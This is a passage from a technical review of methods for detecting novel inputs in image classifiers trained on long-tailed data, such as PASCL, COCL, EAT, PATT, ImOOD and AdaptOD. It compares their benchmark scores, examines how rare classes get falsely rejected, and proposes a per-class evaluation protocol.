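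PASCL's larger improvement is in classification. After the main training, it uses only ID images to fit a second output layer and a second set of normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. Each test image then passes through the network twice, once for the novelty score and once for the label. On ImageNet-LT, overall accuracy rose from 37.6% with outlier exposure to 45.5% with PASCL, and accuracy on the tail classes rose from 20.9% to 36.3%. The label pass doesn't affect the novelty score, so this gain doesn't mean that the detector rejects fewer tail images. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy by class size, but the counts by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the images PASCL falsely rejects are still mostly from tail classes.

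### Giving outliers a class of their own

Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its predictions for outliers evenly over the known classes. This conflicts with training on a long-tailed set, which biases the network toward the head classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds one more class to the classifier, labels every outlier with it, and uses the probability of that class as the novelty score.

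They compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10-LT, both alone and combined with methods designed for imbalanced classification. FPR95 here uses the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, so it can't be compared with PASCL's false rejection rates.

| Added method | AUROC, even spread | AUROC, outlier class | FPR95, even spread | FPR95, outlier class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.76% | 89.91% | 53.19% | 41.13% |
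| Re-weighting | 89.34% | 90.45% | 56.24% | 38.86% |
| Classifier normalisation | 89.58% | 90.95% | 52.84% | 37.91% |
| Logit adjustment | 89.46% | 91.56% | 53.38% | 36.50% |

The outlier class cuts FPR95 by 12 points but leaves AUROC almost unchanged. It also benefits from the methods for imbalance, which did little for outlier exposure. This is likely because the outlier class competes directly with the known classes for probability, so strengthening the truck class takes probability from the outlier class. With outlier exposure, strengthening the truck class mostly takes probability from other known classes.

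EAT, the method of Wei and colleagues, uses several outlier classes, on the grounds that textures, street scenes and animals have too little in common to fit into one. It adds 3 such "abstention" classes for CIFAR-10-LT and 30 for CIFAR-100-LT. Nobody has labelled the outliers, so the network supplies the labels itself:

1. Pass an outlier through the current network.
2. Find which abstention class has the largest logit.
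3. Train the network to predict that class for this outlier.
4. Repeat at the next step, when the label may have changed.

If the three abstention logits are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the outlier gets the first label and training strengthens that choice. Similar outliers tend to get the same label. At test time, the novelty score is the total probability of all the abstention classes, averaged over three output layers that share one set of embeddings.

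Wei and colleagues report that EAT has an AUROC of 92.87% on CIFAR-10-LT and 75.45% on CIFAR-100-LT, both about two points above PASCL. They measured the contribution of each component on CIFAR-10-LT with house numbers as the novel images. Removing the self-assigned labels lowered the AUROC from 97.9% to 84.9%. But ordinary outlier exposure has an AUROC of 95.1% in the same test, so EAT's advantage over it is 2.8 points, much smaller than the 13-point drop. With a single output layer instead of three, EAT had an AUROC of 97.1% and falsely rejected 13.9% of ID images, compared with PASCL's 96.6% and 12.2%. Much of EAT's lead over PASCL on this test therefore comes from averaging several classifiers.

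Wei and colleagues also tested whether a strong long-tailed classifier is enough to detect novel inputs. GLMC, a method built for accuracy, classified 54.5% of the known images correctly but had an AUROC of only 65.0%. Adding EAT raised the AUROC to 73.1% and lowered accuracy to 52.3%.

Refined separate class learning, by Feng and colleagues, also starts from an outlier class. Their plot of embeddings showed that adding this class alone doesn't fully separate tail images from novel ones.

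### Calibrating the outlier class

Miao and colleagues' full method, COCL, adds two training losses and one correction after training to the single outlier class.

The first loss gives each tail class a prototype, a learned vector that represents the class. The loss resembles PASCL's, except that it pulls a tail image toward its class's prototype instead of toward other images of the class. The prototype is present in every batch, even when the batch contains only one image of the class or none, but it is still learned from the class's few training images.

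The second loss keeps outliers away from the head classes. For an outlier o, it takes the most distant other outlier in the batch, o′, and a random head image h, and computes

max(0, ‖z(o) − z(o′)‖² − ‖z(o) − z(h)‖² + margin)

The loss is zero only when the head image is at least the margin further from o than the most distant outlier. The loss therefore gives outliers a separate region and stops the head classes from spreading into it.

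The correction applies logit adjustment, with strength τ, to the known classes and leaves the outlier logit unchanged. With τ = 1 on CIFAR-10-LT, the airplane logit rises by 0.9 and the truck logit by 5.5. This multiplies the odds of "airplane" against "outlier" by 2.5 and the odds of "truck" against "outlier" by 248.

This protects rare classes directly, but like every method that divides by a tiny frequency, it can inflate a small probability assigned to a rare class. Suppose the network gives a novel image a 90% probability of being an outlier, 9% of being an airplane and 1% of being a truck. The correction lowers the outlier probability to 25%, mostly because it inflates the 1% for truck. A smaller τ would reduce this effect.

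The table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10-LT.

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on tail classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class only | 89.91% | 41.13% | 56.52% |
| With tail prototypes | 91.23% | 34.27% | 57.10% |
| With the head loss | 91.08% | 35.28% | 56.92% |
| With both losses | 91.74% | 33.85% | 57.30% |
| With the correction only | 92.06% | 34.41% | 76.57% |
| Everything | 93.28% | 30.88% | 77.90% |

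The correction needs no extra training, yet on its own it raises AUROC slightly more than the two training losses together and accounts for nearly all of the gain in tail accuracy. The full method is better than the correction alone, so the losses also help, but a large part of COCL's success comes from moving the boundary rather than improving the embedding.

Miao and colleagues also tested head and tail images separately against the novel images, so of these methods, theirs has the clearest measurements on rare classes.

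| Training set | Method | AUROC, head | AUROC, tail | FPR95, head | FPR95, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | Outlier exposure | 95.97% | 82.60% | 20.57% | 72.10% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Outlier class | 95.79% | 84.84% | 22.67% | 52.73% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | COCL | 96.34% | 91.91% | 19.59% | 34.30% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Outlier exposure | 84.42% | 64.08% | 70.17% | 92.48% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Outlier class | 83.85% | 66.11% | 67.94% | 82.53% |
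| CIFAR-100-LT | COCL | 87.73% | 74.85% | 66.01% | 77.01% |

With outlier exposure on CIFAR-10-LT, the AUROC is 13 points lower for tail images than for head images. COCL reduces the gap to 4 points without harming the head classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, where tail classes have far fewer images, COCL reduces the gap from 20 points to 13.

The FPR95 columns use a separate threshold for each group. A COCL detector that accepts 95% of the tail images in CIFAR-100-LT would also accept 77% of the novel images. A deployed detector with one threshold for all classes would reject more than 5% of the tail images, but how many more can't be calculated from these figures.

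### Making more tail examples

Another approach adds artificial examples to the tail classes. EAT cuts a patch from a tail image, pastes it onto a head image or an outlier, and keeps the tail label. A truck pasted onto an outlier is still labeled a truck, so the network has to use the object rather than the background to tell tail images from outliers. The patch may miss most of the truck, so these composites get a weight of only 0.05 in the loss.

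With house numbers as the novel images, pasting raised the AUROC from 96.6% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10-LT. On CIFAR-100-LT, where classes are smaller, it raised the AUROC more, from 79.5% to 83.1%, and cut false rejections from 55.9% to 47.8%. The larger gain is encouraging, but pasting changes only the background, so the composites still show the same few trucks or snakes.

He, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, create the variation among embeddings instead. Their method, PATT, scales every embedding to length 1 and models each class by a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Its density is

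Z(κ_y) · exp(κ_y · μ_y·z)

where μ_y is the mean direction of class y, κ_y says how tightly the class clusters around it, and Z(κ_y) is a normalising constant. In 512 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries. This model replaces them with the single number κ_y, which a small class has a better chance of estimating.

PATT could then draw artificial members of each class and use them for contrastive training, but drawing enough of them at every step would be slow. He and colleagues instead calculate what the loss would be with infinitely many. The average of exp(z·z′/τ) over all members z′ of class j has an exact formula,

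A_j = Z(κ_j) / Z(‖κ_j μ_j + z/τ‖)

and the loss for an image of class y becomes

−log [ π_y A_y / Σ_j π_j A_j ]

The class shares π_j work as they do in logit adjustment. The truck class's share is one hundredth of the airplane class's, so the network has to make a truck image much more similar to its own class to reach the same loss. Every training step includes every class, even those with no image in the batch.

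The artificial members lie around the estimated mean, though, which for the rarest classes is estimated from only five images. If all five show young snakes, the model generates variations on young snakes. The method of He and colleagues can smooth out a class's training examples but can't add an appearance missing from them.

PATT makes a second adjustment after training. It measures how much each number in the embedding contributes to the predicted class, using outliers and an equal number of ID images from every class. It divides each contribution by the frequency of the class, then subtracts the outliers' total from the ID total. It rescales the results to between 0 and 2 and uses them to weight the embedding of every new image. This increases the numbers that matter for tail classes and reduces those that matter for outliers. On CIFAR-100-LT, taking an equal number of images per class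 allows at most five from each unless some are reused, so a few photographs can strongly influence the weights.

He and colleagues report that PATT improves AUROC by 4.3 points and accuracy by 8.4 points on ImageNet-LT. They also criticize the earlier methods PASCL and EAT for classifying head images less accurately than a network trained only to classify. They split classification accuracy into head and tail classes, as the PASCL paper does, but this split doesn't show which known images the detector rejects.

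### Correcting for class frequency in the loss

Liu and colleagues build the correction factor β(x) from their ImOOD theorem into the training loss. β(x) is large when the classifier thinks an image belongs to a rare class and small when it thinks the image belongs to a common one. The network has one extra output, g(x), which gives the probability that an image is ID as 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Usually, training would apply the standard two-class loss to g. ImOOD applies it to g − Δ instead, with

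Δ = log[(β − 1) · e^g + β]

If a training image of a truck has β = 15 and g = 0, the detector gives it a 50% chance of being ID. Its Δ is 3.4, which raises the loss from 0.69 to 3.4 and pushes g for trucks up much more strongly. An outlier that looks like an airplane, with β = 0.26 and g = −2, has a Δ of −1.8. This raises its loss from 0.13 to 0.61 and pushes g further down. The loss therefore acts on both of the errors that Liu and colleagues counted.

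The formula gives no valid Δ for some of the outliers where a correction matters most. When β is below 1, the logarithm is defined only if the detector's current ID probability is below β. This rules out, for example, an airplane-like outlier with β = 0.26 to which the detector assigns a 50% probability of being ID. If β multiplied the odds instead of the probability, Δ would be log β, which is defined for every image. Liu and colleagues limit the problem by never letting Δ be negative for ID images or positive for outliers, and by adding a penalty whenever β times the ID probability exceeds 1.

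After training, the detector uses only g and does not compute β. The results below show the effect of adding the loss to several existing detectors on CIFAR-10-LT.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 89.91% | 91.52% | 34.06% | 30.64% |
| Energy | 90.27% | 91.41% | 34.42% | 31.81% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.26% | 89.30% | 42.74% | 39.54% |

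All three detectors improve by a similar amount, although the distance-based one, the Mahalanobis distance, still performs worse than the other two. Two recent post-hoc methods that use the geometry of embeddings did worse on this training set. NECO, which uses the pattern of neural collapse, had an AUROC of 85.2%, and fDBD, which measures distances to the classifier's decision boundaries, had 87.9%.

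ImOOD helps less when the imbalance is milder. Combined with PASCL, it beats PASCL alone by 1.9 points of AUROC at an imbalance ratio of 100, and by 0.4 points at a ratio of 50. A correction for class frequency should help less as the classes become more balanced, although the milder setting also leaves less room for improvement.

Liu and colleagues counted false rejections by class size. With the threshold set to catch 95% of novel images, ImOOD rejected fewer tail images than PASCL on all three benchmarks, and it assigned fewer of the novel images it missed to head classes. The errors remained uneven, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem "has not been fully solved" because tail classes still have too few training images.

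### Learning about novelty during use

Training outliers may differ from the novel inputs a detector later receives. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* that the distribution of energy over the known classes differs clearly across six common test sets of novel inputs. Their method, AdaptOD, therefore keeps updating its estimate of the distribution of novel inputs while the detector is in use.

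For each class j, AdaptOD stores P_j, the average of exp(f_j) over the outliers, where f_j is the logit. An input's familiarity is then

Σ_j exp(f_j) / (1 + P_j)

so a high logit counts for less if outliers often have a high logit for the same class. Suppose outliers tend to look like airplanes, with P = 9 for airplanes and 0 for trucks. A novel image has exp(f) = 20 for airplane and almost nothing for truck, while a real truck has 2 for airplane and 8 for truck. The plain sums are 20 and 10, which makes the novel image look more familiar. The corrected sums are 2 and 8.2.

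During use, AdaptOD treats an input as novel if its plain sum falls more than three standard deviations below the average for ID training images, and includes that input in the averages P_j. This requires no retraining and very little memory. Miao and colleagues say that the method performs nearly as well as it would with labels showing which inputs were truly novel.

The detector learns from its own false rejections, so falsely rejecting an input from a rare class makes further false rejections more likely. If a fifth of the inputs it treats as novel are really trucks like the one above, P for trucks drifts toward 1.6, and the next truck's familiarity falls from 8.2 to 3.3.

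The cut-off can also be too low to have any effect. A sum of exponentials is never negative, so if the standard deviation of the sums exceeds a third of their average, the cut-off falls below zero and the averages never change. If the logarithms of the sums are normally distributed, the standard deviation of those logarithms must stay below about 0.32 to keep the cut-off above zero.

AdaptOD's training loss is meant to help with both problems. It divides exp(f_j) for each image by the total of exp(f_j) over the whole batch, so every class has the same total, however many images it has. Further terms balance these values across classes and across images. Miao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on all three long-tailed benchmarks. In practice, the outcome depends on which inputs arrive and in what order, so testing on one novel dataset at a time is easier than testing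 on a mixture in which real trucks are rare.

### How much progress do the scores show?

Several of these methods were tested with the same networks, outliers and test sets. The table gives their AUROC, using a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR sets, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-LT and the usual training outliers for each dataset.

| Training | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 89.77% | 72.91% | 66.33% |
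| PASCL | 90.99% | 73.32% | 68.00% |
| EAT | 92.87% | 75.45% | 69.84% |
| COCL | 93.28% | 78.25% | 73.87% |
| ImOOD with PASCL | 92.93% | 74.23% | 74.69% |
| ImOOD with COCL | 93.55% | 78.50% | 75.84% |

FPR95 is missing because the papers define it differently. PASCL's false rejection rate of 33.4% on CIFAR-10-LT, for example, becomes an FPR95 of 42.9% under COCL's definition. Liu and colleagues list the 33.4% in the same column as COCL's 30.9%, so COCL's lead appears to be 2.5 points instead of 12.

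Scores rise steadily down most of the table, but results for the same method vary between papers as much as they did for EnergyOE on ImageNet-LT. On CIFAR-100-LT, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 71.1% for EnergyOE, while Miao and colleagues report 76.4%, which is higher than both PASCL and EAT. On ImageNet-LT, the COCL paper reports 71.9% for its method, two points below the rerun by Liu and colleagues in the table. Rankings based on one or two points are therefore unreliable, but COCL's lead over plain outlier exposure is too large to dismiss as variation between papers.

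How much the added losses help also depends on the novel images. With CIFAR-100-LT as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the novel set, Miao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 62.6% for outlier exposure and 62.1% for COCL. PASCL had 62.3%, and PASCL with ImOOD had 61.5%. None of the added losses helped when the unknown classes closely resembled the known ones. The average gains came from easier cases such as house numbers, on which COCL raised the AUROC from 81.8% to 89.2%.

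### Training without collected outliers

All the methods in the table depend on a large collection of outliers, and PATT uses outliers both in training and in its later adjustment. Such a collection can harm rare classes if it contains unlabelled members of them. Suppose a snake species has five labelled photographs and also makes up 0.01% of a set of 300,000 outlier images. The network would then be trained on 30 pictures of the species marked "outlier" and only five marked with its name. PASCL would push the representations of these two groups apart, even though they show the same species.

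One alternative is to create artificial outliers. VOS, an earlier method, samples points from the sparse regions around the embeddings of the known classes and trains on them as if they were novel. Liu and colleagues combined VOS with ImOOD, without real outliers, and tested the combination on the imbalanced subset of ImageNet that Jiang and colleagues had used to test their class-frequency correction.

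| Novel images | AUROC, Jiang and colleagues | AUROC, ImOOD with artificial outliers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 82.51% | 86.15% |
| SUN (scenes) | 80.08% | 81.29% |
| Places (scenes) | 74.33% | 77.57% |
| Textures | 69.58% | 72.82% |

The gain averages 2.8 points. ImOOD had the advantage of retraining the network, while Jiang and colleagues only corrected the scores of an already trained one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of artificial outliers.

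Placing artificial outliers in sparse regions brings back the basic problem with density, because the regions around rare classes can also be sparse. If the region around five truck embeddings is sparse, some outliers may land where new trucks would appear, and the network would learn to reject those trucks. VMF-GOS, by Peng, Yu and colleagues, also generates outliers from the geometry of the embeddings, so its separate results by class size are the right way to check for this harm.

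Real outliers may matter less for some training methods than for others. In Peng, Chen and Gu's results with HPM on ImageNet-100-LT, leaving them out lowered PATT's AUROC by only 1 point but EAT's by about 5.

### Encoders trained elsewhere

A network pretrained on a large, varied collection doesn't have to learn what a snake looks like from five photographs. Its embeddings may cluster different views of a rare class more tightly than those of a network trained only on the long-tailed set. But the stored bank of training images stays imbalanced whichever network computes the embeddings.

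By the density formula, a better encoder can still help if it tightens the known classes without moving novel inputs closer to them. Suppose that in 10 dimensions the k-th neighbour distance is 1 for a typical airplane, 1.58 for a truck because its class is 100 times smaller, and 1.5 for a novel input. The detector wrongly ranks the truck as more novel than the novel input. If a better encoder halves the spread of both classes and leaves the novel input where it was, the distance falls to 0.5 for the airplane and 0.79 for the truck but stays at 1.5 for the novel input. The truck is still 1.58 times as far from its neighbours as the airplane, but the detector now ranks it as less novel than the novel input.

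This works only if the encoder treats the novel input differently. An encoder that has learned to ignore lighting, posture and background may also move an unknown truck-like vehicle closer to the known trucks. If the vehicle's distance also halves, to 0.75, the order is still wrong.

The measured benefits are mixed. In experiments by Udayangani and colleagues, pre-training alone improved AUROC little or not at all. Their full method adds information from a graph of neighbouring images. MARVEL, which combines several expert classifiers, also starts from a pre-trained network but still had trouble with diseases withheld from training.

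Liu and colleagues tested a detector built on CLIP, a much stronger encoder trained on images together with text, on ImageNet-LT. The detector, ID-like, had an AUROC of 72.1%, while ImOOD with COCL had 75.8% using an ordinary ResNet-50 and half a million outliers. The two differ in their outliers as well as their encoders, so the result doesn't show that CLIP represents rare classes poorly. A fairer test would give both encoders the same bank and outliers, and compare how many tail images each one rejects.

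## Do the benchmarks show whether rare classes are safe from false rejection?

Most benchmark scores average over all known classes, so a detector can score very well and still reject every image from several rare classes. To compare how many rare-class images two detectors reject, we need a rejection count for each class.

### What a 95% acceptance rate can hide

CIFAR-100's test set has 100 images of each of 100 classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of these images rejects 500, which could be every image of five classes.

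Suppose a detector gives all images of five rare classes higher novelty scores than any novel input, and ranks everything else correctly. A threshold that accepts the other 95 classes still rejects every novel input, so the detector's FPR95 is zero. Its AUROC is 95%, far better than any result on CIFAR-100-LT described so far.

More classes could be hidden if inputs arrived at the training frequencies of CIFAR-100-LT. The rarest 39 classes have 5 to 29 training images each and 522 in total, which is 4.8% of the roughly 10,850 images. Adding the 40th class would raise the share to 5.1%. A detector in use could therefore reject every image from 39 of the 100 classes and still accept 95% of known inputs. An operator who monitors only the overall rejection rate would miss the problem, but it would be visible on the balanced test set, where the same detector would reject 39% of known images.

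The remedy is to calculate the false rejection rate of each class y at the single threshold t that the detector will use:

R_y(t) = (test images of class y that score above t) / (all test images of class y)

The overall false rejection rate is the average of the per-class rates, weighted by how often each class occurs. The smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT has a frequency of 0.046%, so an increase in its false rejection rate from 5% to 100% adds only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate.

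Worst-class reporting gives the largest R_y(t) of any class, which tends to be too high because it is the largest of many noisy estimates. If each of 100 classes had a true rate of 5%, the worst would typically appear to have a rate of about 11% in a test with 100 images per class. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the test images to find the worst classes and the other half to measure their rates.

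### Near and far novel inputs

Novel inputs can be far from the training classes, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, or near them, such as an unknown snake species that resembles a known one. Wang and colleagues' results for PASCL on CIFAR-10-LT show how much the choice between far and near test inputs matters. The false rejection rate here is the share of known images flagged as novel when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones.

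| Novel images | AUROC | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 96.6% | 12.2% |
| Textures | 93.2% | 23.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 93.2% | 26.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 91.4% | 33.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (mostly objects and animals) | 87.1% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (mostly objects and animals) | 84.4% | 57.3% |

Leaving out the house numbers and textures would raise the average false rejection rate from 33.4% to 41.2% without any change to the detector.

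Near novel inputs are the more useful test for rare classes, since a far one, such as a house number, is unlikely to be confused with a rare snake. But "near" and "far" don't have fixed meanings. Anudeep and Sundaresan count a chest X-ray taken from the side as near for a classifier of frontal X-rays, although it may show a disease the network was trained on. Such an input tests how the detector responds to a new viewpoint, so it doesn't show whether the detector can tell a rare disease from a new one.

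A detector's average over near inputs can also hide its worst errors. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on some bird species or aircraft variants and tested them on others. A detector based on softmax confidence accepted 16% of the unknown birds overall, but 44% of those to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence.

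A stronger encoder raised the share of known aircraft images that the system both accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknown aircraft that the system accepted from 48% to 87%. Chen and colleagues' method, which checks whether the predicted class has enough similar training images to justify accepting the input, reduced that second share to 7% but rejected 70% of the known aircraft. The study wasn't about rare classes, but it shows how many false rejections a detector may need to make to catch near novel inputs.

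### Novel test sets that contain known classes

Benchmarks used to treat every image from another dataset as novel. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and Tiny ImageNet as the novel set, a detector was scored as wrong for recognising a Chihuahua as a dog. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) corrected this with the SC-OOD benchmark, which Wang and colleagues use for their CIFAR experiments.

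To relabel the images, Yang and colleagues first found whole classes that match a known class, such as six dog breeds in Tiny ImageNet, and counted all their images as ID. They then looked for individual images that show a known class under an unrelated label. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images and 1,305 of the 36,500 images in Places365 became ID.

Detectors that had seemed nearly perfect on Tiny ImageNet did much worse after relabelling. FPR95 here is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) images. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about outliers.

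| Detector | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.5% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.6% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned to tell the datasets apart by low-level differences between their images. A calculation supports this. The ID test set now has 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet. To accept 95% of these 11,207 images, a detector must accept at least 647 of the 1,207, or 54%. If it can't tell the known Tiny ImageNet images from the novel ones, it also accepts about 54% of the novel ones, which is close to the results for ODIN and energy. By the same reasoning, AUROC should be about 95%, but all three measured values are lower, so this doesn't explain the whole decline.

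The relabelled images exposed the fault because they make up 10.8% of the ID test set. If they had made up less than 5%, the detectors could have rejected them all and still had an FPR95 near zero. SC-OOD corrects the labels, but the rejection of a small class can still go unnoticed.

### Rare classes hidden among the training outliers

Mislabelled images can do more harm in training, especially to rare classes. If an outlier set mistakenly includes 30 airplane images, they make little difference to an airplane class with 5,000 labelled images. But in the earlier example of a snake species with five labelled photographs, 30 photographs of that species in the outlier set would outnumber the labelled ones six to one.

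Yang and colleagues tested an outlier set that contained known classes, using Tiny ImageNet's training images as outliers for balanced CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure improved detection but lowered classification accuracy from 94.9% to 91.9%, which they attribute to the hidden ID images. Their remedy is a filter:

1. Sort all labelled and unlabelled training images into 1,000 groups with similar embeddings.
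2. Find the groups in which more than 80% of the images are labelled examples of one class.
3. Move the unlabelled images in those groups into that class, and treat the rest as outliers.

The filter raised accuracy to 92.3% and lowered FPR95 from 50.5% to 40.9%, but it can hardly help a class with five labelled images. A group containing all five meets the filter's threshold with one unlabelled image (5 of 6, or 83% labelled) but not with two (5 of 7, or 71%). If the 30 hidden snakes join the five labelled ones in a group, only 14% of the group is labelled, and all 30 are still treated as outliers.

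Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that such filters leave many known images among the supposed outliers. Their method uses two energy thresholds to select confident ID images and confident outliers, and discards the images in between. This should keep rare-class images with intermediate energies from being used as outliers in training. But if the network already scores a rare class as novel, the method may select images of that class as confident outliers, and training will reinforce the error.

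Another option is to soften the label given to outliers. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the laser scans that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings. Earlier work took its outliers from points in these scans that belong to none of the training classes, but Li and colleagues found that many of these points come from ordinary objects such as rubbish bins and parking meters. They therefore train the network to give the points a novelty probability of at least 0.9, without pushing it to 1. The network would still learn to give a high novelty score to any rare known object among them, so the outliers would still need to be searched for hidden members of the tail classes. For a class with five images, somebody could check the 100 outliers closest to each one, at most 500 images in all.

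### Should a rare class count as known?

Some researchers want the detector to reject rare classes. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues used 14,427 cases of skin disease covering 225 conditions. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as known and the other 199 as outliers. Each outlier condition had too few cases to classify, but together they made up 22% of the dataset.

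Guha Roy and colleagues divided the 199 rare conditions into 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing. Their network has a separate output for each of the 68 outlier conditions used for training, some of which have only one or two cases. The novelty score is the sum of these outputs' probabilities. An extra loss term trains the network to identify a case as an outlier, even if it picks the wrong outlier condition.

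With several outlier classes, the AUROC was 79.4%, compared with 75.6% for a single outlier class and 72.1% for the maximum softmax probability without outliers. Training on more kinds of outlier helped, since the AUROC was only 73.1% with 17 training conditions. An ensemble of five networks reached 83.0%. Guha Roy and colleagues think their test may underestimate performance in practice, because in real use some of the test conditions would also have appeared in training.

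Wang and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of the task in the long-tailed benchmarks. PASCL pushes rare classes away from the outliers, while the dermatology network learns to treat rare conditions as outliers. A detector that rejects every rare class would do well on the dermatology benchmark and badly on the long-tailed ones.

The penalty for each kind of error can help determine which definition suits a use. Guha Roy and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to declining to diagnose a known condition. They describe these values, which a dermatologist checked, as rough approximations. Accepting a class that the network labels correctly with probability a then carries an average penalty of 1 − a, which is lower than the penalty for rejecting it only if a is above 50%.

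On ImageNet-LT, PASCL labels 36.3% of the tail images correctly. Accepting them all would incur an average penalty of 0.64 per image, which is more than the penalty for rejecting them all. On CIFAR-10-LT, COCL labels 77.9% of the tail images correctly, so accepting them all would incur an average penalty of only 0.22. Medical penalties don't necessarily apply to either dataset, but the comparison shows that preventing false rejection isn't much use if the classifier then gives the wrong label.

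Treating rare classes as novel therefore makes sense when the classifier can't name them reliably and both rare and new cases go to the same expert. Rare classes should count as known when the correct name leads to a different action, such as choosing an antivenom for a snakebite. The choice also depends on how much expert review it requires. In the dermatology data, even perfect rejection of the rare conditions would send more than one case in five to an expert.

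### Artificial and natural tails

The long-tailed CIFAR sets are made by discarding images at random, so the 50 remaining truck images are a fair sample of the original 5,000. The rare images in a natural collection can be much less representative. Five photographs of a snake species may show the same animal on the same afternoon, so even a good detector could reject a photograph of another snake of that species because the surroundings are different. A species that is rare in the data because it is hard to identify may also be mislabeled.

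Cai and colleagues built a marine-species dataset for LUNA with 106 known classes and 25 unseen ones. The dataset is naturally long-tailed, and its unseen classes are near novel inputs because they are also marine species. But the reported results are averages over all species.

Anudeep and Sundaresan used realistic images from three medical datasets but set the class sizes artificially. They report average reductions in FPR95 of 8% to 37% compared with earlier methods, but these figures are also averages over the known classes.

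Even among the 26 known conditions in the dermatology data, some are naturally rare. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 68.1% on these data, four points below that of the maximum softmax probability. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest that some known conditions had too few cases to estimate a covariance in 512 dimensions.

Guha Roy and colleagues also broke down their ensemble's results by clinical risk and skin type, though not by known condition. The AUROC was 89.2% for high-risk outliers, 81.4% for medium-risk ones and 83.3% for low-risk ones. For the darkest skin types it was 94.3%, compared with 77.3% for a simpler ensemble. That comparison uses 28 known cases and 18 outliers. A standard approximation puts the margin of error on the 77.3% at about 15 points either way, and they warn against firm conclusions.

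Laser scans are naturally imbalanced because roads and buildings cover far more of a scene than bicycles do. Li and colleagues say the number of points per class can vary by several orders of magnitude. They also criticise earlier benchmarks for treating minority classes as novel, because those classes don't resemble real road hazards. On STU, a benchmark with real hazards, their method had an average precision of 61.3%, over ten times the previous best. Average precision is the share of flagged points that are novel, averaged over a range of thresholds.

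This measure can reveal false rejections that the overall rate hides. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, of which 100 belong to an armchair on the road and 200 to a bicycle. A detector that flags both objects as novel falsely rejects only 0.2% of the known points, but its precision is 33%. The low precision indicates a problem but doesn't identify the bicycle as the cause. The 200 points also come from a single bicycle, so they are weak evidence of how the detector treats bicycles in general.

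### A test for rare classes

CIFAR-100 would be a good starting point for a test because its classes come in 20 groups of five related classes. Holding out one class from each group leaves 80 known classes and 20 novel ones, each related to four of the known classes.

1. **Vary class size with the total fixed.** Existing comparisons usually change both. When Wang and colleagues halved the imbalance ratio of CIFAR-10-LT to 50, false rejections with outlier exposure fell from 34.7% to 24.7%, but the training set also gained about 1,600 images. With 80 known classes, these three training sets all have about 8,750 images:

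| Imbalance ratio | Images in largest class | Images in smallest class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 |
| 10 | 278 | 28 |
| 100 | 500 | 5 |

2. **Rotate the rare classes.** Put the classes in random order and build ten versions of each imbalanced set, moving every class eight places along the order each time. Each class then takes ten different sizes. Comparing its false rejection rate when it is common and when it is rare separates the effect of size from the difficulty of the class. The choice of tail can matter a lot, as the unstable results of Jiang and colleagues' cosine correction showed.

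3. **Use near and far novel inputs.** Report the 20 held-out classes separately from far inputs such as house numbers. Remove images of both known and held-out classes from any training outliers, and check whether a pre-trained encoder has already seen the held-out classes.

4. **Report k and the threshold.** For a nearest-neighbour score, give k and the number of classes with fewer than k training images. State whether the calibration images are balanced or follow the training frequencies, and report the results of both choices.

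5. **Report every class.** Give each class's false rejection rate with a confidence interval, and the share of near and far novel inputs that the detector misses at the same threshold. A detector could otherwise avoid false rejections by accepting everything.

The number of test images determines how much a class's rate can show. If the detector rejects 5% of a class's test images, the 95% confidence interval is:

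| Test images in the class | Images rejected | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 500 | 25 | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, which is too few to distinguish a false rejection rate of 5% from one of 10%. That takes about 500. Even if the detector rejects none of a class's images, it takes 59 images to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. With five test images and no rejections, the true rate could still be as high as 45%.

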